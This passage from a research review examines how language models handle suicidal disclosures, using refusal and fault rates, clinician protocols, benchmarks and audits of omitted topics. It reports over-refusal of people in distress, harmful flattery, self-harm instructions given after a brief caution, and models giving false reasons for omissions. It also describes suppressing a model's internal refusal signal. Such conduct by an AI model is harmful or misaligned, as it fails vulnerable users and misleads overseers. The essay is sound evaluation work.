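- In the protocol condition, the prompt had no label but included instructions that the researchers had developed with clinicians.
- In the combined condition, the prompt included both the label and the protocol.

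GPT-5-nano then judged every reply without being told which model or condition had produced it. A reply counted as a refusal if it declined to help, only referred the person to someone else, or offered sympathy that would fit almost any post. A separate check covered 29 faults, such as overlooking signs of suicide risk, giving wrong information about a service, or agreeing with a harmful belief. The table shows the results for the Reddit posts, where "flagged" means a reply had at least one fault.

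| Model | Refused, baseline | Flagged, baseline | Flagged, label | Flagged, protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.3% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% |
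| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |

Only a few models refused often. Across the three datasets, Phi-4-mini refused 20.9–28.4% of disclosures, Llama 9.5–18.9% and GPT-4o mini 3.3–7.0%. The other five refused at most 2.9% on any dataset.

These rates may be lower than people would encounter in practice, because even the baseline prompt asked for kindness. GPT-4o mini never explicitly refused a disclosure under that prompt, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues frequently got the stock refusal when they sent it messages with no instructions. Their messages were also different, so the prompt may not fully explain the difference in refusals.

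Refusals account for only part of the missing support. MedGemma, a medical model, refused almost no one but had the most flagged replies. Its main fault was inattention, which the judge found in 58% of its replies. Even for Phi-4-mini, at least 28% of replies were flagged without being refusals, a minimum that assumes every refusal was also flagged. A reply that responds warmly to someone's breakup but ignores their wish to die also leaves out the subject of suicide, and a count of refusals would miss it.

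The label made models more likely to engage but did not reliably improve their replies. Llama's refusal rate on the Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, about 175 fewer refusals, while the number of flagged replies rose by about 245. Gemma's replies to the posts from X became more attentive, but the share with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included advice to escalate when it wasn't appropriate and irrelevant or unreliable sources of help.

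The worse results in the label condition may not be due to models knowing about the risk, because the prompt also told them not to mention the labels explicitly. This instruction might have led a cautious model to avoid naming suicide, which the judge could then have counted as inattention. The instruction wouldn't explain Gemma's bad information, however.

### What the clinicians' protocol added and removed

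The protocol divides posts into three levels of concern. At the crisis level, the model should say plainly that it is worried about the person's safety, acknowledge their distress, give emergency and crisis-line numbers, encourage them to contact someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe now. At the middle level, it should also ask directly about suicidal thoughts and may suggest a brief coping exercise. At the lowest level, it should help with what the person asked for and not raise suicide unless the post calls for it.

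The protocol alone significantly reduced flagged replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three datasets). Refusals also fell among the models that had refused most. The protocol and label together significantly reduced flagged replies in all 24 comparisons, and only 1.9–6.6% of replies still had a fault.

Both exceptions involved the posts from X. The rate for gpt-oss-20b halved, from 14.8% to 7.4%, but there were too few posts to rule out chance. Gemini's rate barely changed, and inattention rose from 7.8% to 15.2% of its replies. When the label set the level of concern, inattention fell to zero. Gemini had probably assigned many of these posts to the lowest level, where the protocol barred it from bringing up suicide.

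The size of the improvement partly reflects how the researchers measured it. The protocol includes instructions to do much of what the judge looked for, such as responding to signs of risk, and its ready-made crisis numbers make a model less likely to invent them. The test also relied on GPT-5-nano rather than people in distress, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't establish whether anyone would feel supported or seek help.

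The protocol is itself a restriction. In a crisis, it limits the reply to about 150 words and forbids coping exercises, general advice and problem-solving. Van Meter and colleagues counted guidance on coping as evidence-based content and regretted its absence. A model that followed the protocol perfectly could therefore do well in one study but omit some of the content Van Meter and colleagues were looking for. Clinicians may have good reasons to keep a chatbot's reply short when someone is in immediate danger, but the omission is deliberate and a user would not know about it.

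### A refusal signal learned from other requests

Goel and colleagues also examined why models refuse disclosures. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Earlier research had found that these numbers differ consistently between requests a model refuses and those it accepts. This pattern, known as the *refusal direction*, tends to be strong when the model is about to refuse.

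The researchers identified the signal by comparing a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. They left all requests about suicide or self-harm out of this comparison, then measured the signal's strength in the disclosures.

The signal predicted refusals well in the two models that refused most. If we randomly pick one disclosure that Llama explicitly refused and one that it engaged with, the refused one will have the stronger signal 88–93% of the time, depending on the dataset. For Phi-4-mini, the figure is 73–90%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most of the other models refused too few disclosures for a meaningful test.

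Suppressing the signal in Llama and Phi-4-mini greatly reduced refusals, but increased the share of flagged replies in five of six comparisons.

This experiment is better evidence of a cause than most of the cases so far, because the researchers changed something inside the model and the refusals changed too. HeadRoom's posts, for example, could only be compared with other texts. A mechanism that helps models reject harmful requests evidently also contributes to over-refusal when people disclose suicidal thoughts. The experiment covered only two small models and, as Goel and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the models mistake a disclosure for a dangerous request.

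The protocol also weakened the signal. To test whether it helped only by preventing refusals, the researchers strengthened the signal again in Phi-4-mini while leaving the protocol in place. They used a set of Reddit posts that included all those the model had refused at baseline. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but flagged replies rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%, compared with 44.7% without the protocol. Most of the benefit therefore came from the protocol's instructions on what to write.

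### Harmful answers and missing referrals

Other models fail by saying too much. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies to 17.5% of messages about self-harm and 6.4% of those about suicidal ideation. For self-harm, the rate was 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout and 2.9% for GPT-4o mini, while GPT-5-nano's rate was below 1.2% in every category. Grok often began with a brief caution and then gave detailed instructions. A program that checked only the opening words might class such a reply as safe.

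All the models had trouble with indirect messages, such as a request for dangerous information that doesn't mention any intention to use it. This is the opposite of over-refusal, because the model treats a sign of crisis as an ordinary question. GPT-4o mini's scores are approximate. They were within one point of the human raters' scores 84% of the time, while the human raters were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

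*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) also found that the help models gave was mostly incomplete. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and, for each one, a checklist of what a good reply should contain. Three language models then checked the replies of 25 models against these checklists. The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%.

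The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those on avoiding moralising, but only 46.0% of those on calming the situation. When models met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they still missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time.

That last figure includes many conversations in which the model still offered some route to human help. Rein and colleagues had a language model classify 200 of the conversations with a missing step, and one of the authors checked a subset. Only 5.5% of the 200 offered no route to human help at any point. Most of the others offered generic or incomplete guidance, such as a crisis line but not the particular service the clinician had specified. If the sample is representative, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations in which they had recognised a crisis (0.353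 × 0.055).

One model failed more clearly, returning no reply in 7.5% of conversations. Rein and colleagues attribute this to a safety filter, which blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. These blocks would have raised the model's score on a test that counted every blocked reply as safe.

The researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first, though its Llama 4 Maverick ranked last. A different panel of judges produced nearly the same ranking. The length of the replies may have affected the ranking more than Meta's stake did. Muse Spark's replies had a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across the models, and it fell to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length.

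*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compares Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, Ash, with OpenAI's models. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, a commercial interest that is hard to disregard. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, 0.4% of Ash's replies were harmful, compared with 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2.

Ash also avoided many harmless questions. The researchers used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated for risk. The GPT-5 models directly answered every "very low" risk question, while Ash directly answered about 5%. The GPT-5 models directly answered 34–79% of the "high" risk questions, and Ash answered none.

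Ash answered 5% of the very-low-risk questions, 27% of the low-risk ones and 18% of the medium-risk ones. These figures hardly support the claim by Stamatis and colleagues that Ash adjusted its directness to the risk more appropriately. Ash was cautious at every level, and a chatbot that avoids nearly all questions about suicide will give few harmful answers to them. An indirect reply may still be kind and useful, but the test didn't measure that.

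In an unusually large check of real use, the same study had an AI judge search 20,000 conversations with Ash for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had missed, and confirmed 80 cases. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of them, and the other three involved self-injury. This is reassuring about referrals, although nobody reviewed the conversations that the judge did not flag. The check shows little about whether the rest of Ash's replies helped.

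General chatbots appear to make referrals less consistently, at least for teenagers. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes an October 2025 study in which general chatbots failed to direct simulated teenagers to a helpline or similar resource in about a quarter of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse.

Mpathic, a Seattle company that builds benchmarks for AI systems, tested six major models. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Restrictions that respond to explicit words would produce this pattern, but so would a general weakness at inferring what people leave unsaid.

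Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports that companies have strengthened their safeguards on suicide and self-harm but have left out nearly all other conditions, including eating disorders and substance use. A model could therefore be too restricted on suicide and too permissive on another condition that often affects the same person.

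### Laboratory figures on self-harm and over-refusal

AI companies' own published results tend to look much better. Anthropic sorts its test messages about suicide and self-harm into clearly risky, benign and ambiguous requests. In December 2025, its newest models responded appropriately to 98.6–99.3% of the clearly risky requests.

Anthropic's maximum refusal rate of 0.075% applies only to the benign group. Indirect expressions of distress are in the ambiguous group, so the rate doesn't show how often the company's models refuse someone who hints at wanting to die.

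Over-refusal has remained rare in Anthropic's 2026 models. Claude Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of benign requests across all subjects tested, down from 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the company's report on Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but that its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable in harm-reduction contexts.

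In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests but showed "some regressions" in its responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company largely addressed these by changing its app's system prompt, and said it was working on a training fix for later models. That prompt doesn't apply to the API, so a counselling service built on Fable 5 would not have received the correction automatically. Anthropic has since released newer versions, most recently those announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

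OpenAI's scores for following its self-harm rules with teenagers are similarly high, at 0.977 and 0.987. Neither company's scores are comparable with those of Rein and colleagues, who gave credit for specific helpful actions as well as for avoiding harm. A reply that only expresses concern and gives a helpline could pass a company's test but miss half the items on a clinician's checklist.

### Whether a chatbot should keep talking

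People who work on suicide prevention disagree on how much a chatbot should engage. A researcher quoted in Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* wants it to say "I cannot help you" and tell the person to call professionals immediately. This is close to the stock reply that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues scored as only partly appropriate. In Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, a Meta spokesperson describes a similar approach for teenagers, saying the company trains its AIs to avoid "age-inappropriate discussions" of self-harm and suicide with them and to connect them with expert support.

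The argument for stopping is that a chatbot can't check on anyone, call a relative or notice that a person has stopped typing because they are in danger. An unhelpful conversation might also delay a call to someone who can. But a person who has just told a chatbot something they have told nobody else may take a refusal as a reason not to try again. Sentio, a training programme for therapists, found in *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* that only two of six models, Claude and Grok 3, consistently invited people to continue. It sets out both arguments and says more research is needed to decide between them.

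Long conversations have their own dangers. In a study by Rein and colleagues, trained testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, trying to draw out bad behaviour. Eighteen contained at least one violation. The most common was flattering or agreeing with the user in harmful ways, which occurred in 15. These failures did not depend on the model refusing, and tests that use a single post would have missed them.

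Reducing refusals can conflict with reducing harm, because a model that answers more people can give more harmful replies even if the quality of its replies stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people disclose suicidal thoughts to a model that refuses 200 of them and gives harmful replies to 1% of the other 800, or eight people. If the developer eliminates the refusals and the rate stays at 1%, ten people receive harmful replies, but 198 of the 200 who would have been refused get a reply that isn't harmful.

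Most people would probably accept that trade-off if refusals do real harm, but not if a refusal with a phone number works nearly as well. The evaluations score only the text of replies, so they can't show which is true. Researchers would need to find out what people did next, including whether those who were refused called the number.

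## Audits that map what a model leaves out

Researchers who test chatbots' replies to suicidal users know in advance which subject to check, but there is no list of everything else a model might leave out. Three audits have looked for these unknown omissions. One searched for topics that models refuse to discuss, another for facts missing from their answers, and a third for ideas that appeared in a model's reasoning but not in its answer.

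### Searching for refused topics

*Refusal discovery* is the task of finding all the topics a model declines to discuss. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and a program for it. The program gets a model to name subjects it avoids, then uses each one to find related subjects, much as a search engine's crawler follows links from page to page.

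Models can be wrong about what they refuse, so the program tests each subject. It has the model write six requests for help with the subject and then respond to them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the subject counts as refused. An earlier version of the test mostly asked what the model thought of each subject and missed refusals that depend on the form of a request, such as a question about the model's personal preferences.

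Outsiders usually can't tell how complete such a search is, because few companies publish what they trained a model to refuse. Rager and colleagues therefore started with Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose public safety training data cover 36 topics. According to the abstract, the program recovered 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the detailed results add up to 30, which fits the stated recall of 0.83. Asking the model directly what it wouldn't discuss recovered 28 with fewer prompts. The program was more useful with DeepSeek-R1, where it found political topics that direct questions had missed.

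One of Tulu's 36 topics is "Mental Health crisis", listed under "malicious uses" next to fraud and defamation. Both methods found this topic. A model that learns to refuse requests in this category could plausibly also refuse people who need support, though we can't tell from the label what the training examples contain.

Rager and colleagues then searched four models whose safety data are not public, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. "Self-harm and Suicide" counted as refused for all four. However, a model that refuses three requests for suicide methods and answers three about prevention gets the same result as one that refuses all six, so an auditor would need to test the two kinds of request separately.

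The search also can't detect a model that answers every request but leaves suicide out, or show whether developers intended a refusal. It requires a kind of access that Anthropic offered for Claude but OpenAI and Google did not for their models.

### Scoring what an answer omits

Noels and colleagues measured omissions separately from refusals. They analysed 156,486 descriptions of 2,371 political figures, written by 14 models in up to six languages. A judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each description with lists of international crimes, human rights and UN development goals. For each item, it recorded whether the description credited the person with advancing it, accused them of harming it, did both or did neither. The researchers expected a description to include any accusation or praise that appeared in at least 80% of the models' descriptions of that person.

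In English, GPT-4o omitted at least one widely reported crime for 9% of the 310 relevant figures from one group of developed countries. The Chinese model Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but often omitted information, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have considered it unusually open.

The 80% threshold can hide omissions well before every model avoids a subject. With 14 models, at least 12 must mention an item for it to count. The audit can detect omissions by two models, but if a third also leaves the item out, the item falls below the threshold and the audit detects none of them. Agreement among models is therefore a poor standard for suicide content.

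An audit of suicide content would instead need a standard that comes from people, such as a reference corpus for synthetic posts or a clinicians' checklist for advice. It would replace the list of crimes with subjects such as a passive wish to die, a plan, a past attempt and self-harm without suicidal intent. The auditors should also compare texts of similar length, because Noels and colleagues did not adjust for length and the models that omitted most also tended to write less.

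An audit can also get a clear standard by asking a model to repeat a text, since anything missing is then an omission. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,121 Wikipedia pages. When asked in April 2025 to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced a text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". The same method would work with people's accounts of suicidal thoughts, but a model that repeats such an account might still avoid writing one. OpenAI's rules, for instance, are more lenient about text the user supplies.

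### Comparing reasoning with the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a subject appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model was evidently able to bring it up. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, audited DeepSeek-R1 by comparing its reasoning with its answers. They asked it in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China.

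Twelve requests (1.9%) produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the answer contained none of the topic's keywords although the reasoning contained at least one. This didn't happen with any of 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, but if ordinary topics had the same 11.1% rate, a sample of 20 would still include no such cases about 9% of the time. A finer measure, the number of keywords in the answer divided by the number in the reasoning, was significantly higher for the comparison topics, so the difference is probably real.

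Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated the result as the answer R1 should have given. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "government" and "transparency", which suggests political caution. But they also included "review", "suggestion" and "improve". V3 may have used these words because it was critiquing the reasoning as a draft, in which case their absence from R1's answers would be little evidence that R1 withheld them.

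Like the study by Noels and colleagues, this audit concerned political content. To adapt it to suicide, an auditor could ask a model to write a post by someone with severe depression, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions suicidal thoughts that the post leaves out. The auditor could no longer use keywords from the prompt to measure omissions, because an open-ended prompt shouldn't mention suicide.

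Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer can't reveal a subject that is missing from both. The model may also skip its reasoning, as DeepSeek-R1-70B did in 96% of refusals in a test set that Rager and colleagues assembled for it.

The reason a model gives for an omission may be wrong. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave length as one reason for declining to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

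### An invented audit of suicide content

Suppose auditors collect 1,000 posts that people wrote about their depression in response to open-ended questions, and 80 mention suicide. The auditors give a model the same questions, and 2 of its 1,000 posts mention suicide. They then make 100 direct clinical requests, such as asking for a training case about a patient with suicidal thoughts. Clinicians judge that 95 of the results meet the request.

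The gap is too large to be due to chance. Even if the model's posts were so similar that they carried only as much information as 100 independent posts, the chance of seeing no mentions at a true rate of 8% would be only 0.02%.

The model can write about suicide, since it did so for 95 of 100 direct requests. That result also makes it unlikely that a filter accounts for the shortage of posts mentioning suicide. If the model mentioned suicide as often as people do, a filter would have to block about 98% of those posts to leave 2 among 1,000 saved posts, and the logs would contain about 85 blocked requests. A filter that strict would be unlikely to let through 95 direct requests on the same subject, unless their clinical wording made them look safer.

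The remaining explanation is *avoidance by default*, meaning the model can write about suicide but rarely does unless asked. The table shows how the results would differ under the other two explanations.

| Explanation | Open-ended posts that mention suicide | Direct requests that succeed | Errors or blank replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance by default | 2 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 | Few |
| Inability | 2 of 1,000 | 10 of 100 | Few |
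| Blocking | 2 of 1,000 saved posts | 10 of 100 | Many |

Auditors should identify blocking from error codes and finish reasons rather than from a refusal's wording, because training alone can evidently produce a standard refusal. Noels and colleagues attributed identical refusals to filters, but *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical. Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can run without a provider's filter, also relied on one stock sentence.

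The auditors should also make the direct requests both with and without clinical wording, because a model might write a case for a clinician but refuse the same request from someone who mentions no profession.

### Tying avoidance to a safety restriction

A model may avoid a subject by default because of safety training, a preference for typical answers, or training to stick to the question. To separate these causes, auditors need to compare the subject with an equally common but unrestricted one, such as the death of a parent, and compare versions of the model from different stages of training.

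Open models make it possible to test how safety training changes what a model leaves out. Tulu-3-8B's developers published their training data, and the untuned model it is based on, Llama-3.1-8B, is also available, so someone could repeat the tuning with and without the safety examples. The table gives invented results per 1,000 posts.

| Source of the posts | Mention suicide | Mention a parent's death |
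|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 80 |
| Model before tuning | 70 | 72 |
| Model tuned without safety data | 45 | 46 |
| Model tuned with safety data | 2 | 44 |

Here, ordinary tuning reduces mentions of both subjects by about the same amount, while the safety data remove almost all mentions of suicide and barely affect mentions of a parent's death. The last two rows are the most useful comparison because both versions can receive the same prompts, whereas the untuned model would need the opening of a post instead of a question.

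Outsiders usually can't change a commercial model's training, but they may be able to change its filter. Where the provider permits it, they should run the same version of the model on the same prompts with the filter on and off. If mentions of suicide rose from 2 to 45 with the filter off, the filter would be responsible for the difference. If the count stayed at 2, the most likely cause would be the training or a hidden system message.

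### Matched questions from patients and doctors

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) audits models using 60 clinical scenarios, written by a physician, in which good advice was likely to conflict with safety training. Forty-four of them form 22 pairs, in which a patient and a doctor ask about essentially the same case. If a model gives the doctor information that it withholds from the patient, it didn't leave that information out because it was unable to provide it.

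One pair concerns suicidal thoughts. The table shows average omission scores on a scale from 0 (the reply offers a workable way forward) to 4 (it doesn't engage at all).

| Model | Patient asks | Doctor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

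Claude left out little when a doctor asked, so its scores suggest that it was avoiding the subject with patients. Llama did badly with both doctors and patients, which looks more like inability. GPT-5.2 seems to have done worse with doctors, but blank replies scored 4, which may explain the difference. In a larger run, GPT-5.2 returned nothing for 8 of 10 requests in the doctor's version and for none in the patient's.

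Of the study's 86 blank replies, 85 had used the full output allowance of 2,048 tokens, so GPT-5.2 may have run out before it wrote anything visible. A filter that reacts to clinical language could also produce the pattern of blank replies. Gringras had not saved the finish reasons, which record why each reply stopped and might have settled the question.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned all the scores in the table, including its own. By its scoring, it omitted more with patients than with doctors, by an average of 0.65 points over all 22 pairs. With Gemini 3 Flash as an independent judge, Claude's gap was only 0.06 and Llama's was 0.83, so the choice of judge changes which model appears to withhold more from patients.

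A checklist provides better evidence of avoidance. Before the test, Gringras listed the actions a good reply should include and marked those likely to conflict with safety training. Across five models, replies to patients scored 68.9% on the marked actions, while replies to doctors scored 82.0%. On the other actions, the scores were almost equal (71.2% and 72.9%). General incompetence wouldn't lower scores mainly on the marked actions. But the result comes from only eight pairs of questions, Claude again did the grading, and the questions in each pair differed in wording and some clinical details.

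### Missed hints and unreliable judges

A keyword search can make a gap look larger than it is. Suppose that, besides the 80 explicit mentions in our invented audit, another 40 human posts only hint at suicide, and that 38 of the model's posts do the same. A search for "suicide" and "suicidal" would find 80 human posts and 2 from the model, a fortyfold difference. Including the hints would bring the totals to 120 and 40, a threefold difference. The subject would still come up less often in the model's posts, but much of the gap in the keyword search would come from the model's less explicit wording.

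The auditors can check for this by reading a random sample of the posts the search didn't flag. If they read 200 of the model's 998 unflagged posts, they should find about eight hints, enough to show that the keyword count is misleading.

Models are much better at noticing mistakes than omissions, so a judge model that reads all the posts may still miss what they leave out. In one experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a model reviewed lists that contained either a word that didn't belong or a gap where a word should have been. It was given all 15 candidate words and a clear rule for choosing among them. It beat chance by 0.28 at catching the wrong words but by only 0.04 at restoring the missing ones. Identifying what a long post about depression has left out is a much harder task.

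A model used as a judge may also miss omissions because of its own safety training. If it has learned that a brief referral is a good reply to a suicidal person, it may not mark another model's brief referral as incomplete. The scoring rules can also cause a judge to miss omissions. In Gringras's study, Gemini 3 Flash gave a perfect score to 86.6% of the replies in which Claude found an omission. Gemini's rules allowed at most 1 point for omission if the reply offered any workable next step, so a refusal that sent the patient to an emergency department scored well. Two physicians who used the same rules mostly agreed with Gemini, so a more capable judge would probably not have helped.

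It is safer to ask a judge whether a particular post mentions or hints at suicide than to ask it what is missing. Auditors should first test the judge on posts written by people and labelled by clinicians, including many that refer to suicide only indirectly, and report its recall. They should also count any posts that the judge refuses to assess.

### Models that change without notice

An audit describes a model at one time and in one form. Dai and colleagues repeated their audit every two weeks in the summer of 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, the share of pages about Israel's global image that GPT-4.1 refused to repeat rose from 20% to 60%. For GPT-5, the share of refused pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, a difference of two pages. OpenAI did not announce either change.

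Some apparent changes in what a model refuses are due to chance. When Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 100 times to repeat a page on anti-abortion movements, it refused 75 times, although it had not refused the page in earlier rounds. At a constant refusal rate of 75%, two tries would give different results 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), so an auditor who tries each prompt once per round could easily mistake a chance difference for a new policy.

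The way a company runs a model can also affect what the model refuses. Perplexity had retrained a version of DeepSeek-R1 to remove political censorship and found none in its own tests. Rager and colleagues found that a compressed version of the retrained model, which uses less memory, refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full version discussed. Perplexity had been offering customers the compressed version and fixed the problem by April 2025. Auditors should therefore test the version that people use.

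Methods of counting refusals also go out of date. Dai and colleagues relied on lists of phrases such as "I can't repeat" and needed an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, newer models vary their refusals more and give more reasons, which makes any fixed list less reliable.

Cost discourages auditors from repeating their tests. Each round with GPT-5 cost Dai and colleagues between $150 and $210, and running every prompt many times could cost a hundred times as much. Most of the expense came from thousands of long articles. A thousand 200-word posts would require less than 2% as much text, so at those prices an auditor could spend a few dollars a month to check whether a model still leaves out suicide.
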